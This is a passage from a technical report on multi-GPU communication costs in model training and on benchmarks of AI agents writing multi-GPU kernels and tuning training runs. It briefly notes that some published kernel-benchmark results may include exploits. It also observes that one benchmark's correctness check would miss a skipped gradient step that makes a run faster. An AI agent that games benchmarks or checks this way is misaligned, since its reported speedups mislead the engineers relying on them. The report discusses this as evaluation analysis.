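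These figures leave out latency, which matters little for large transfers. Hu and colleagues put it at about 1 to 6 microseconds per step, depending on the NCCL protocol. Even at 6 microseconds, 14 steps add only 0.08 milliseconds. But for a 64 KB message over NVLink, the transfer takes less than a microsecond and latency adds at least 14, so a faster link would hardly help.

Latency also grows with the size of the ring. With 1,024 GPUs, the data each one sends rises only from 1.75 to 2 times $S$, but the latency of the ring's 2,046 steps could total 12 milliseconds. *SHORTCUT* (2025) compares the ring with recursive doubling, which moves the same amount of data in $2\log_2 n$ steps, or 20 for 1,024 GPUs. NCCL also has a tree-shaped algorithm and chooses between it and the ring based on the message size and the layout of the machines.

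*KernelSight-LM* (2026), a simulator for language-model inference, finds that a similar formula closely fits measured NCCL times when its constants come from measurements. Constants from a data sheet are riskier. *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* (2026) estimated that communication would take 1.34 milliseconds per step when a model generated text on four workstation GPUs, but a profiler measured 3.5 to 5.3 milliseconds.

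The ring estimate is also not a speed-of-light bound, because a different algorithm can beat it. NVIDIA's recent NVSwitch chips, which connect the GPUs in a node, can do the additions. *One Kernel for All Your GPUs* (Sul, Lim and colleagues, 2025) explains that each GPU then sends its data once and receives the finished result once. For 1 GB at 450 GB/s, that would take 2.2 milliseconds instead of 3.9.

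### Hiding communication behind computation

Communication lengthens a training step only when the GPU has no computation to run at the same time. Engineers call the part that they can't overlap with computation "exposed communication." The table shows how the two all-reduce times affect a step with 20 milliseconds of computation, assuming ideal overlap.

| | Inside one node | One GPU per node |
|---|---|---|
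| All-reduce | 3.9 ms | 35 ms |
| Step without overlap | 23.9 ms | 55 ms |
| Step with ideal overlap | 20 ms | 35 ms |
| Exposed communication | 0 ms | 15 ms |
| Ideal step if all kernels were twice as fast | 10 ms | 35 ms |

The last row shows why a speedup on a kernel benchmark may not make training faster. Doubling the speed of every kernel halves the step time within one node but saves nothing across eight nodes, because the GPUs just spend longer waiting for the network.

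The simplest way to overlap communication with computation is to split the data into chunks. The backward pass computes gradients for the last layer first, so the GPUs can start summing those across GPUs while they work on the earlier layers. The first layer's gradients arrive at the end, when no computation is left to overlap with their communication. Smaller chunks shorten this final transfer, but each chunk adds the latency again. If every step takes 6 microseconds, cutting 1 GB into 100 chunks raises the total latency on eight GPUs from 0.08 to 8.4 milliseconds.

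Programs usually put communication and computation on separate streams so that they can run at the same time. Jin and colleagues scheduled this overlap by hand. To save memory, their system recomputes some activations during the backward pass while other data is in transit. Single-GPU benchmarks that ban extra streams exclude a basic tool of distributed training.

Separate streams don't help when a computation needs data that is still in transit, such as the tokens for an expert. Jin and colleagues fuse the transfer and the matrix multiplication into one kernel. It starts on the tiles already in local memory and processes each remote tile after a signal in GPU memory shows that it has arrived. On six mixture-of-experts models, this made the affected pairs of operations 1.2 to 4.7 times as fast. Whole training iterations became 7.1% to 12.9% shorter.

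Overlap slows computation, because communication uses some of the same hardware. NCCL splits each collective into channels, and each channel occupies one of the GPU's SMs. The transfers also read and write the same main memory as the kernels. If communication took up a tenth of the SMs for the whole step, 20 milliseconds of computation would become about 22. Inside one node, overlap would then save 1.7 milliseconds instead of 3.9.

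The loss can be larger for a kernel whose blocks exactly fill the GPU. For example, NVIDIA's 108-block matrix multiplication would take nearly twice as long on an A100 if communication occupied even one of the 108 SMs.

### What ParallelKittens found

*ParallelKittens* (Sul, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured these trade-offs and built a small set of programming tools around them. Part of the problem is choosing how to move the data. A copy engine is a separate unit on the GPU that moves large, contiguous blocks on instructions from the CPU. The Tensor Memory Accelerator (TMA) is a unit inside each SM that lets a single thread start a transfer and carry on with other work. Threads can also move data with ordinary load and store instructions, which pass it through their registers. The table gives results for B200 GPUs, whose NVLink has an advertised speed of 900 GB/s in each direction.

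| Mechanism | Best speed | Message size for good speed | SMs needed | Can use the switch to add data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy engine | 726 GB/s | 256 MB | none | no |
| TMA | 669 GB/s | 2 KB | about 15 | no |
| Register instructions | 628 GB/s | 128 bytes | about 76 | yes |

The copy engine looks best on speed and SM use alone. It suits moving whole weight matrices, but not expert parallelism, where the tokens for each GPU are scattered in small pieces. TMA handles small pieces well but can't use the switch's addition hardware, so the slowest mechanism in the table may give the fastest all-reduce.

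The programmer also has to decide which SMs communicate. If every SM both computes and communicates, all the tensor cores stay busy, and threads can signal each other within an SM in about 64 nanoseconds, compared with about 832 between SMs. For a matrix multiplication followed by a reduce-scatter, this was 1.2 times as fast as setting aside a few SMs for communication. When the multiplication was followed by an all-reduce, setting aside a few SMs to run the all-reduce through the switch was 3.62 times as fast as having every SM do both, because otherwise each GPU had to send every result to all the others.

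Sul and colleagues also derive when a fused kernel can hide a reduce-scatter completely. Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of $K$ products. A tile of $m$ by $n$ entries takes $2mnK$ operations to compute and $smn$ bytes to send, where $s$ is the number of bytes per entry. At $R$ operations per second and a bandwidth of $B$, computing takes at least as long as sending if

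$$\frac{2mnK}{R} \ge \frac{smn}{B}, \quad\text{or}\quad K \ge \frac{sR}{2B}$$

For BF16 on an H100, this gives a $K$ of about 2,200. The measurements on eight H100s agree fairly well.

| K | Multiplication alone | With reduce-scatter | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2.07 ms | 6.48 ms | 68% |
| 1,024 | 2.92 ms | 6.61 ms | 56% |
| 2,048 | 5.57 ms | 7.53 ms | 26% |
| 4,096 | 11.78 ms | 11.83 ms | under 1% |
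| 8,192 | 23.29 ms | 25.33 ms | 8% |

The rule doesn't explain why some communication reappears at 8,192, but it shows why splitting a layer over more GPUs has diminishing returns. Tensor parallelism divides $K$ between the GPUs. The experts in the largest model that Jin and colleagues tested are 14,336 wide, so each of eight GPUs would have a $K$ of 1,792, which is already below the threshold. A faster multiplication kernel raises $R$ and therefore the threshold, which makes the communication harder to hide.

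NCCL itself adds some overhead because both GPUs have to confirm they are ready before each transfer, and the data passes through a small intermediate buffer. Sul and colleagues made all-reduce up to 1.79 times as fast by reserving the destination memory in advance and writing to it directly. The next table shows their results for fused kernels on eight H100s in one node.

| Operation | Compared with | Speedup |
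|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication with a collective | cuBLAS and NCCL, without overlap | 1.06–1.68 |
| Matrix multiplication with a collective | Flux, tuned by hand | 0.97–2.33 |
| Matrix multiplication with a collective | Triton Distributed, a compiler | 1.07–5.63 |
| Ring attention, for long texts | xDiT | 1.07–4.08 |
| Attention with all-to-all | YunChang | 1.01–1.39 |
| First half of a mixture-of-experts layer | Comet, tuned by hand | 0.92–1.22 |

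The abstract's top speedup for data and tensor parallelism, 2.33 times, comes from the comparison with Flux, which performed poorly on some matrix sizes. The best result against plain cuBLAS and NCCL was 1.68 times. Sul and colleagues measured single operations, not whole training steps, but they report that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, is adopting the software for large-scale training.

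More gains of this kind are probably possible. In the talk *Can LLMs Write Fast Multi-GPU Kernels?*, Arora (2026) reports that most simple programs built on PyTorch and NCCL run at less than half the speed the hardware allows, even when that limit accounts for the links between GPUs. Her examples come from a benchmark of 87 multi-GPU problems.

### New ways to fail

A single-GPU kernel that is wrong usually crashes or returns bad numbers. A program for several GPUs can also stop without any error message. Suppose a programmer wants to log the average loss and puts the all-reduce inside a branch that only rank 0 runs. Rank 0 then waits forever for the other ranks to join, which is called a deadlock. NVIDIA's documentation warns that every rank must call each collective with the same amount and type of data, or the program may hang, crash or corrupt its data.

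It can be worse if ranks call collectives in different orders. One rank might sum layer A's gradients and then layer B's, while another starts with B. If the two layers differ in size, the run will probably hang or crash. If they are the same size, the library may add one rank's gradients for A to the other's gradients for B, and training continues with meaningless gradients. Such errors are easier to make in large runs, because each rank belongs to several groups at once, such as one for tensor parallelism and one for data parallelism.

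After a hang, an engineer first has to find out which collective stalled and which rank failed to join it. AMD's guide recommends turning on the communication library's log to find the collective. NCCL has a function that cancels operations in progress so a program can recover from a failure instead of waiting forever.

Races, the timing errors that can affect threads on one GPU, also occur between GPUs. A fused kernel might, for example, multiply a tile before all of it has arrived. NCCL has several protections against this. One protocol sends 8 bytes of flags with every 120 bytes of data, so the receiver can tell that the data is complete. This works only if the hardware writes all 128 bytes as a unit, so NCCL turns the protocol off on machines that can't guarantee it. A custom kernel that leaves out such protections may be faster and pass every test on one machine, then corrupt data on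 another.

In *CommBench*, a benchmark of GPU communication code, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) say that such code is harder to write and debug than single-GPU code, partly because of this need to coordinate many devices over unreliable links. They add that writing it requires knowledge of networking as well as GPUs, and that there are few realistic examples to train models on.

One slow GPU can make a correct program much slower. An all-reduce can't finish until every GPU has contributed, so if seven GPUs take 20 milliseconds and the eighth takes 26, all eight take 26. If each GPU independently has a 0.1% chance of being slow in a step, about 0.8% of steps are delayed with eight GPUs and 64% with 1,024.

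A run can also slow down when every GPU is working properly. Jin and colleagues found that when they divided long texts between GPUs, some parts needed more computation than others, and the most uneven batch often held back the whole run. A slow link has the same effect. In a ring, each GPU waits for the one before it, so if one of the eight network links dropped to half speed, the 35-millisecond all-reduce would take about 70 milliseconds. *Don't Let a Few Network Failures Slow the Entire AllReduce* (2026) presents an algorithm for this situation.

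### From one node to many

Inside a node, a GPU can read and write another GPU's memory directly over NVLink. Hu and colleagues describe a longer path between nodes. The GPU places the data in a buffer, a helper thread on the CPU tells the network card to send it, and the receiving node's card writes it into a buffer on that node. If the GPU and its network card are connected to the same switch inside the server, the card can access GPU memory directly. Otherwise the data passes through the CPU's memory, which adds copies at both ends.

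The lower bandwidth also changes which designs make sense. At 50 GB/s instead of 450, hiding a reduce-scatter requires a $K$ of about 19,800 instead of about 2,200, which is wider than most layers. Jin and colleagues report that extending tensor parallelism across nodes has pushed communication above 50% of the total in some cases. They use pipeline parallelism between nodes because it sends activations only between consecutive groups of layers. Inside each node, they split the texts and the experts.

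How a model is split across GPUs can matter more than the speed of any one transfer. In the 352-billion-parameter model that Jin and colleagues trained, each token goes to three experts. By their formulas, distributing whole experts across eight GPUs requires 3/8 as much communication as splitting every expert across all eight. They also halved gradient traffic by sending gradients in 16 bits instead of 32, and summed them in 32 bits to protect accuracy.

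With several GPUs per node, the network can be faster than the one-GPU example suggests. NCCL can send different parts of the data through different network cards, so a node with eight 400-gigabit cards could send up to 400 GB/s. Engineers have to place the ranks carefully to benefit from this, since a poor layout sends data between nodes when it could have stayed within one.

ParallelKittens covers only communication inside a node and leaves the network between nodes to future work. That restriction matters less as NVIDIA connects more GPUs by NVLink. Its GB200 NVL72 system joins 72 GPUs, and the company plans a system with 576 for 2027. But the largest training runs use thousands of GPUs, so some of their traffic would still cross the slower network.

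### How much of the running time is communication?

Published shares vary widely with the model and the way engineers have split it.

| Source | Workload | Share of time spent on communication |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | five unnamed production models, 384 to 1,664 GPUs | up to 20%, 27%, 43%, 53% and 55% |
| Jin and colleagues | ByteDance mixture-of-experts model, forward pass | 43.6% |
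| Jin and colleagues | the same model, all of training | 32% |

Li and colleagues got their data from a partner company, which kept the names of the models confidential. For each model, they report the highest percentage across different numbers of GPUs, so the figures don't describe a typical run. Li and colleagues also don't say whether the figures include communication that overlaps with computation. If they do, removing all communication would save less time than the percentages suggest. Time spent waiting for a slow rank can also look like communication in a profile, but a faster network wouldn't reduce it.

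The ByteDance figures are clearer but apply to models that need a lot of communication. Mixture-of-experts models need two extra all-to-alls per expert layer in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass. Most of the experiments used the H800, a version of the H100 with less than half the NVLink bandwidth, so the same model might spend a smaller share of its time communicating on H100s.

The gains from better communication were still large. On 1,440 H800s, Jin and colleagues trained their 352-billion-parameter model 1.88 times as fast as with Megatron-LM, a widely used open-source training system, cutting the time per iteration from 7.90 seconds to 4.19. They attribute most of the gain in a smaller test to the new ways of splitting the model and to overlap.

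Communication's share of step time is also likely to grow if software stays the same. Between NVIDIA's A100 in 2020 and its B200 in 2024, tensor cores became 7.2 times as fast in BF16, but NVLink became only 3 times as fast and the connections between nodes only twice as fast, according to *One Kernel for All Your GPUs*. Suppose communication took 20% of a step on A100s and didn't overlap with computation. If each part of the step sped up as much as its hardware, communication would take 38% of the step on B200s over NVLink, or 47% over the connections between nodes.

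Developers can reduce this communication time by changing the training method. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model over the ordinary internet, with connections far slower than those in a data centre. Each participant trained its own copy for many steps before exchanging a compressed summary of the changes. The GPUs spent about 94.5% of the time computing and were idle for only 70 seconds per round. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so engineers have to check that the model still learns as well as it would with an all-reduce at every step.

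## Can agents write fast communication code for several GPUs?

Agents can write fast multi-GPU communication code for some common patterns, but much less reliably than they write kernels for one GPU. GPT-5.5 did best in the two main benchmarks of 2026, solving 32% of the tasks in one and 57% in the other with one attempt per task. It solved 98% of KernelBench's single-GPU tasks with five attempts. Newer tests have let agents speed up complete training steps on up to 128 GPUs, but the largest lets them change only settings, not code.

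### ParallelKernelBench

Arora drew her examples of slow multi-GPU programs from Together AI's *ParallelKernelBench* (June 2026), a set of 87 problems. In each problem, the model gets a program written with PyTorch and NCCL and a description of the links between the GPUs. It has to replace the program with a CUDA kernel that moves data directly over NVLink, using memory that every GPU in the group can read and write. All the problems run inside one node.

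The problems come from real codebases, including the training systems Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, and NVIDIA's reinforcement-learning library NeMo-RL. They cover the main ways of splitting a model across GPUs, and other workloads such as distributed Fourier transforms. The table shows how many of the 87 problems each model solved, and how many of its kernels were also faster than the original program.

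| Model | Correct, one attempt | Also faster | Correct, three attempts | Also faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 22 | 36 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 12 | 30 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 | 12 | 31 | 20 |
| GLM-5.1 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

GPT-5.5's correct kernels were usually faster than the baseline, with 22 of 28 beating it according to the table in Together AI's post. The summary at the top of the post says that fewer than a quarter of the correct solutions beat the baseline, but the quarter is a share of all 87 problems. *ParallelKernelBench*, the paper by Chan, Paek and colleagues, states this correctly in its abstract.

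That is partly because the original programs are easy to beat. They don't overlap communication with computation, and more than 90% of them use less than half of what the hardware can deliver. For example, a generated kernel for a matrix multiplication followed by an all-gather cut the time from 320.6 microseconds to 87.9, a speedup of 3.6 times. That is still almost 18 times the theoretical minimum of 4.99 microseconds, though fixed delays probably account for some of the gap in such a short task.

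The models did much better on some ways of splitting a model than on others. The next table shows the number of correct kernels after three attempts for six of the twelve categories.

| Category | Problems | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single collectives | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Context parallelism (splitting long texts) | 12 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Expert parallelism | 11 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
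| Data parallelism with parameters divided up | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Data parallelism | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Tensor parallelism | 17 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

No model solved more than three of the 17 tensor-parallel problems, so the table doesn't support Together AI's claim that tensor-parallel matrix multiplication is among the familiar patterns where the successes are concentrated. These failures are a serious weakness for training, because tensor parallelism produced nearly all the traffic in the large runs that Li and colleagues measured.

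### Why the kernels failed

The weaker models' programs mostly failed to compile. The stronger models more often wrote programs that compiled but returned wrong results or deadlocked. Together AI attributes this to difficulty working out which rank holds which data and in what order the ranks must communicate.

The working kernels also used few of the available ways to move data. Most relied on the copy engine or on ordinary load and store instructions. They almost never used the Tensor Memory Accelerator or the switch hardware that adds data in transit, even where the best speed required one of them. Together AI suggests that models have seen few examples of these newer features.

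Together AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a terminal, compiler output, correctness tests and speed measurements, and let it revise its work. The number of correct kernels rose from 24 to 35, and the number that beat the baseline rose from 12 to 26. Progress stalled after about 20 steps. With this feedback, the model fixed syntax errors, wrong array shapes and simple crashes, but rarely coordination problems between ranks.

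Three independent attempts without feedback produced 30 correct kernels, 19 of them faster than the baseline. The agent loop raised the number of correct kernels by only five and the number of faster ones by seven. Together AI reports this experiment for only one model, so it is weak evidence of how well GPT-5.5 would have done with the same tools.

### Kernels with no public rival

Some of the generated kernels speed up computations for which nobody had published an optimized version. Together AI tested three of them on four H100s with 100 sets of random inputs each.

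Gemini 3 Pro wrote a multi-GPU kernel for the step in NeMo-RL's training loop that calculates how likely a language model was to produce each token, counting only the most likely candidates. The vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is divided between four GPUs, and the original program uses collective operations to gather all of it before filtering out the unlikely tokens. The new kernel avoids those operations by rearranging the pieces through memory the GPUs can access directly. It also fuses the steps that follow, and the overall speedup is up to 2.06x.

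GPT-5.5 wrote the other two. One speeds up Hyena, an alternative to attention based on long convolutions, by up to 1.72 times when several GPUs share a text. Its advantage shrinks as the text gets longer, which limits its value because engineers mainly split long texts between GPUs. The other removes duplicate objects in SAM 3, a model that outlines objects in video, and is up to 1.40 times as fast as the original.

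These results are useful, and the NeMo-RL kernel comes from a real training workload. But the baseline is a plain PyTorch and NCCL program, because no expert version was available. An engineer who spent a week on the same step might have gained as much or more.

### CommBench

The baseline is harder to beat in CommBench, which Ma and colleagues described in August 2026 after posting first results in June. Its 101 tasks have reference solutions that experts wrote or adapted from production code. The tasks include 32 collectives, 25 supporting functions such as connection setup, 19 kernels that combine communication with computation, 16 direct transfers between two devices, and 9 tasks on expert parallelism.

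The model receives a source file with the core code removed and fills in the gaps. The grader checks that nothing else has changed, compiles the program with a hidden script and tests it on random inputs. Ma and colleagues keep the reference solutions private so they don't end up in training data.

CommBench also tests communication between servers. One of its three test systems is a single server with eight B300 GPUs joined by NVLink. The others are NVIDIA servers linked by InfiniBand and AMD servers linked by RoCE, which provides similar direct memory transfers over Ethernet. Both networks run at 400 gigabits per second. The paper doesn't report how many servers each task used.

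The next table shows results for one attempt per task. The third column counts kernels that reached at least 95% of the reference solution's speed, and the fourth is the geometric mean speed of all correct kernels relative to the reference.

| Model | Correct | Correct and near expert speed | Mean relative speed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.4% | 30.7% | 0.81 | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.6% | 25.7% | 0.83 | $0.26 |
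| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.7% | 20.8% | 0.84 | $0.21 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.7% | 18.8% | 0.90 | $0.10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 29.7% | 17.8% | 0.95 | $0.63 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 26.7% | 15.8% | 1.01 | $0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.8% | 12.9% | 1.00 | $0.02 |

Qwen3.7-Max has the highest mean speed mainly because it solved few tasks, and probably the easier ones. GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many, but eight of its kernels were over 40% slower than the reference. In the first version of Ma and colleagues' results, some generated kernels were orders of magnitude slower.

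Many failures came from unfamiliar software. Of the 101 tasks, 70 require a particular library. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek did well with widely used libraries such as NCCL. But GPT-5.5 solved only 17% of the tasks for MSCCL++, a specialized communication library, and DeepSeek solved none. One task is to write an all-to-all in ThunderKittens, a research library for writing kernels, and it needs two kernels of fewer than ten lines each. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 wrote solutions that ran at almost exactly the speed of the expert's. The other five models misused the library's functions and types, and their programs never compiled.

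A person would look up the right function in the documentation. Ma and colleagues propose giving models the documentation too, or training them on examples of communication code. A low score on these tasks is therefore weaker evidence about an agent that can search the web or read the library's source code.

### More rounds for the same money

GPT-5.5 had only one round because of its price, so Ma and colleagues also compared the three strongest models at roughly equal cost. The two cheaper models could revise their code after seeing the results of each attempt, while GPT-5.5 still had one round.

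| Model | Correct | Correct and near expert speed | Mean relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.3% | 45.5% | 1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.4% | 37.6% | 1.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.4% | 30.7% | 0.81 |

At the average prices in the first table, GPT-5.5's budget would pay for about seven rounds of Gemini or nine of Opus. Both models overtook GPT-5.5, and their correct kernels were on average faster than the experts'. Early rounds mostly repaired programs that crashed or didn't compile, and later rounds improved speed.

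This matters to someone with a fixed budget, but it doesn't show that Gemini is better than GPT-5.5 at communication code, because GPT-5.5 had no access to compiler errors or timings. The experiment mostly measures the value of feedback, which raised the share of tasks Opus 4.7 solved from a third to three-fifths.

Feedback can't easily supply knowledge that a model lacks, though. A compiler can report that a file doesn't exist, but not which file the model should have used. DeepSeek rose from 20 correct solutions to 42 in five rounds, but still solved no MSCCL++ tasks and only 4% of ThunderKittens tasks. On one MSCCL++ task, it made up a different file in each of four rounds.

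### A task that every model failed

One case study involves coordination between threads on a single GPU, a building block for overlapping data transfers with computation. Producer threads load a tile of data into shared memory, and a consumer waits at a barrier until the tile is complete and then uses it. The model has to write three short functions in PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language, and the body of a test kernel.

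All seven models failed. The programs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 compiled, but all three let the consumer run before the producers. In GPT-5.5's program, the consumer waited for data that never arrived, so the kernel hung. Gemini's stopped waiting after a fixed number of checks and read a tile that no thread had filled. Opus 4.7's program also tracked the barrier's current round incorrectly.

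The other models made simpler errors. Kimi called a function that doesn't exist. DeepSeek left out a required part of an instruction and repeated the mistake in four rounds in a row, even though the compiler had reported it.

Ma and colleagues attribute the errors to a lack of training data about these instructions, which NVIDIA introduced with the H100's generation of chips. That explanation fits the errors by Kimi and DeepSeek. The mistake shared by the three stronger models looks more like a failure to reason through the order of events, the same kind of failure Together AI observed between GPUs. But these three models had only one attempt at this task, and an agent that saw its kernel hang might have found the cause.

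### Giving the agent a set of choices

*CUCo* (Varadharajan, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) took a more guided approach. Its system starts with a program in which the CPU launches each computation and each NCCL transfer. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrites this program so that GPU threads start the transfers from inside the kernel.

Before writing code, the agent must make eight design decisions. These include how large a chunk to send at a time, which threads start the transfer, how the receiver detects that data has arrived, and whether communication runs after the computation or alongside it. The system then gives the agent documentation for the interface it chose, which addresses a common kind of failure in CommBench.

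The work has two stages. In the first, the agent uses a fixed, cautious set of choices and focuses on writing a correct program. In the second, an evolutionary search tries bolder choices, and the system compiles, checks and times every candidate. The search ran for 10 to 20 generations per workload, took less than two hours and cost about $5 to $11 in model fees.

On four workloads, the agent cut the original programs' running time by 5.3% to 36.2%. One workload was ring attention, in which four GPUs hold different parts of a long text and pass data around a ring. The agent's kernel dedicates one thread block to communication and 80 to computation, so computation can start on each tile of data as soon as it arrives. For one input size, this reduced the time from 1,231 to 1,092 milliseconds.

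Varadharajan and colleagues also compared CUCo with DeepEP, an expert-written library for expert parallelism, on one mixture-of-experts layer. The layer took 7.38 milliseconds with CUCo and 8.42 with DeepEP. CUCo's first transfer was about twice as slow as DeepEP's, but it didn't add to the total time because the GPU was already computing with tokens that didn't have to move.

This is a sensible design, but the result doesn't show that the agent beat the experts at communication. More than half of the saving, 0.58 of 1.04 milliseconds, came from converting numbers to a smaller format more quickly. DeepEP has functions for overlapping transfers with computation, but the comparison ran DeepEP without overlap. An engineer could have built the same schedule with DeepEP's faster transfers.

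It is also unclear how much the eight choices contributed. Simple repeated prompting improved one workload by only 1.1% in 20 generations, while the full system was 17% faster than that result after three generations. But the researchers say the simple version lacked the evolutionary search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choices. When they skipped the first stage, the first five generations all failed to compile or deadlocked, but the final score was only 2.5% lower, so starting from a correct program mainly saved time.

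### How do the same models do on one GPU?

KernelBench-Verified tested two of the same three models, and a newer version of the third, on one GPU. Each cell of the table gives the share of tasks with a correct kernel, then the share with a kernel that was also fast enough. Fast enough means faster than PyTorch on KernelBench-Verified, faster than PyTorch with NCCL on ParallelKernelBench, and at least 95% of the expert's speed on CommBench.

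| Model | KernelBench-Verified, five attempts | ParallelKernelBench, three attempts | CommBench, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% / 53% | 41% / 31% | 57% / 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94% / 41% | 36% / 23% | 34% / 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (3 Pro on ParallelKernelBench) | 91% / 51% | 34% / 22% | 37% / 26% |

The gap is mostly in correctness. About half of GPT-5.5's correct kernels were fast enough on KernelBench-Verified and CommBench, as were three-quarters of those on ParallelKernelBench. Its correct CommBench kernels ran at 0.81 times the experts' speed, close to the 0.85 it reached against production kernels on a single accelerator in Atrex-Bench. But the correct multi-GPU kernels come only from tasks GPT-5.5 could solve, so its code for the others might well be slower.

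The comparison is rough, partly because PyTorch's tuned single-GPU libraries are much harder to beat than the original programs in ParallelKernelBench. The share of fast multi-GPU kernels would probably be lower if they were measured against equally well-tuned code.

The single-GPU scores benefit from more attempts. Going from one attempt to three raised GPT-5.5's score on ParallelKernelBench from 32% to 41%, so five attempts would have raised it a little more, but would hardly have brought it close to 98%.

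Familiarity probably matters more. Several groups have trained models on KernelBench's tasks, while code that uses MSCCL++ or directly accesses another GPU's memory is rare, even compared with ordinary CUDA code. KernelBench also lets a model leave a difficult operation to PyTorch, but ParallelKernelBench requires it to replace the communication library, which an engineer would often keep. Unfamiliar tools and stricter rules may therefore explain part of the gap, with the rest due to real difficulty in coordinating several GPUs.

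Agents with feedback show a similar gap between single-GPU and multi-GPU tasks. Zeng and colleagues list specialized systems that beat PyTorch on 61% to 100% of KernelBench's Level 2 tasks, which use a single GPU, while the Gemini 3 Pro agent beat the baseline on 30% of ParallelKernelBench's tasks. The size of this gap is also uncertain, because the specialized systems used other models and their published results may include exploits.

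### Newer tests with complete models

All three projects tested individual operations on small hardware setups. ParallelKernelBench stays within one node, and CUCo used eight GPUs across two servers but only two GPUs for its mixture-of-experts tests. None trained a complete model, and all the AI models they evaluated date from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

*FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee et al., 2026) tests agents' kernels in complete models, although only for inference. Some of these models run on two or four GPUs, and the tasks include the all-reduce that combines data across them. When kernels were tested separately, those from four of the five agents were on average 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as production kernels. In the complete models, the average speedup was at most 1.25 times, and language models stayed within 6% of their original speed. Only 22 of 110 sets of kernels worked without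 faulty kernels being removed. The overall scores don't separate communication kernels from the others.

*RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to training. Agents start with an official configuration and can change any part of the software, including the kernels. The benchmark's 20 tasks use up to 32 accelerators in four nodes, but only four tasks involve training, and only one of those runs across nodes, using two nodes of eight GPUs each. Across seven combinations of agent and model, 66.2% of results were more than 10% faster than the starting point. Most of these results are for inference, and an agent could get such a gain without changing the communication code.

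The newest models are also only partly covered. Claude Opus 5.5 has scores on ten of the 20 tasks, because its API's safety filters blocked the others. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on all of its 25 infrastructure tasks, ten of them for training, with 12 or 24 hours per task. Of 150 runs by six models, 135 were still improving in the second half of that time. *Infrathon* isn't specifically about communication, but this result is a reason to doubt that today's agents would stall after 20 steps, as Gemini 3 Pro did.

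Other new tests involve several GPUs but don't directly require agents to write communication code. In one task from *Singularity-Bench* (2026), an agent has 12 hours to train a language model by reinforcement learning on four GPUs. It has to decide how to split the GPUs between generating practice answers and updating the model. *InfraDev* (2026) tests six coding agents on changes to AI infrastructure, which can involve coordinated edits to parallelism, memory and communication code.

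### Tuning a training run on 128 GPUs

The largest test, in *ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers complete training steps on 8 to 128 GPUs. The paper describes an agent that Amazon uses to speed up its own training jobs. The agent changes a run's settings, such as how to split the model and which communication library sends tokens to experts, but not the kernels or the training software's code. It reads the logs, states what it thinks is slowing the run, changes one setting or a related group, and measures the effect over a few training steps.

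The table shows the gain in training speed over public configurations. The agent ran on Claude Opus 5.5 for the first four models and on Opus 4.8 for the others.

| Model | GPUs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 8 H100 | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 H100 | 9.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 8 H100 | 17.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64 H100 | 26.4% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 64 B200 | 164.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 128 B200 | 33.9% |
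| Llama-3.1-405B | 128 B200 | 6.8% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 128 H100 | 0% |

The largest gains came where the original settings suited a different job. The MiniMax-M2 configuration was meant for reinforcement learning on 128 GPUs and kept some of its data in CPU memory. Even after tuning, training used only 8.5% of the GPUs' peak arithmetic speed. For Llama-3.1-405B and Mixtral, the agent started from settings that vendors had already tuned for the same hardware and found little or nothing to improve.

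In one of the runs on GLM-4.5, the agent reasoned about communication. It first moved the all-to-all between experts inside each node, which made no difference, so it concluded that the placement didn't matter. Next it turned off tensor parallelism, which sped up the rest of the step. When it later tried sending the expert traffic between nodes again, training became about 38% slower. The agent worked out that the original step had been slow enough to hide this communication, and the faster step no longer did. That run ended with a gain of 54.7%, compared with 22.4% and 24.7% in the other two.

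An ordinary automatic search would have had to find this combination by trial and error. With the same computing budget, the best of three such searches averaged a gain of 7.8% on GLM-4.5, and another language-model tuner found no improvement. Fan and colleagues had given their agent lessons from earlier tuning runs, including some on a related model, and these lessons may explain part of its lead.

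These are good results for a real part of training systems engineering, but they don't show that agents can write the communication code. Checking such code would also be harder. Fan and colleagues compare the loss at the first training step before and after tuning, and reject the new settings if the two losses differ by more than 5%. In a test with deliberate faults, this check missed every fault that affected only the weight update, such as leaving out the step that combines gradients across GPUs. Without that step, each GPU would train on its own gradients, and the program would run faster because it communicates less.

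## Which training systems skills do kernel tasks exercise, and which do they miss?

Kernel tasks exercise four skills that engineers also need for large training runs: finding the bottleneck, reasoning from hardware limits, managing memory and keeping calculations accurate. They involve little of the work that arises only when many machines run together for weeks, such as deciding how to split the model, finding the one machine that has stalled, or judging whether a jump in the loss comes from a fault.

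### Skills that both jobs need

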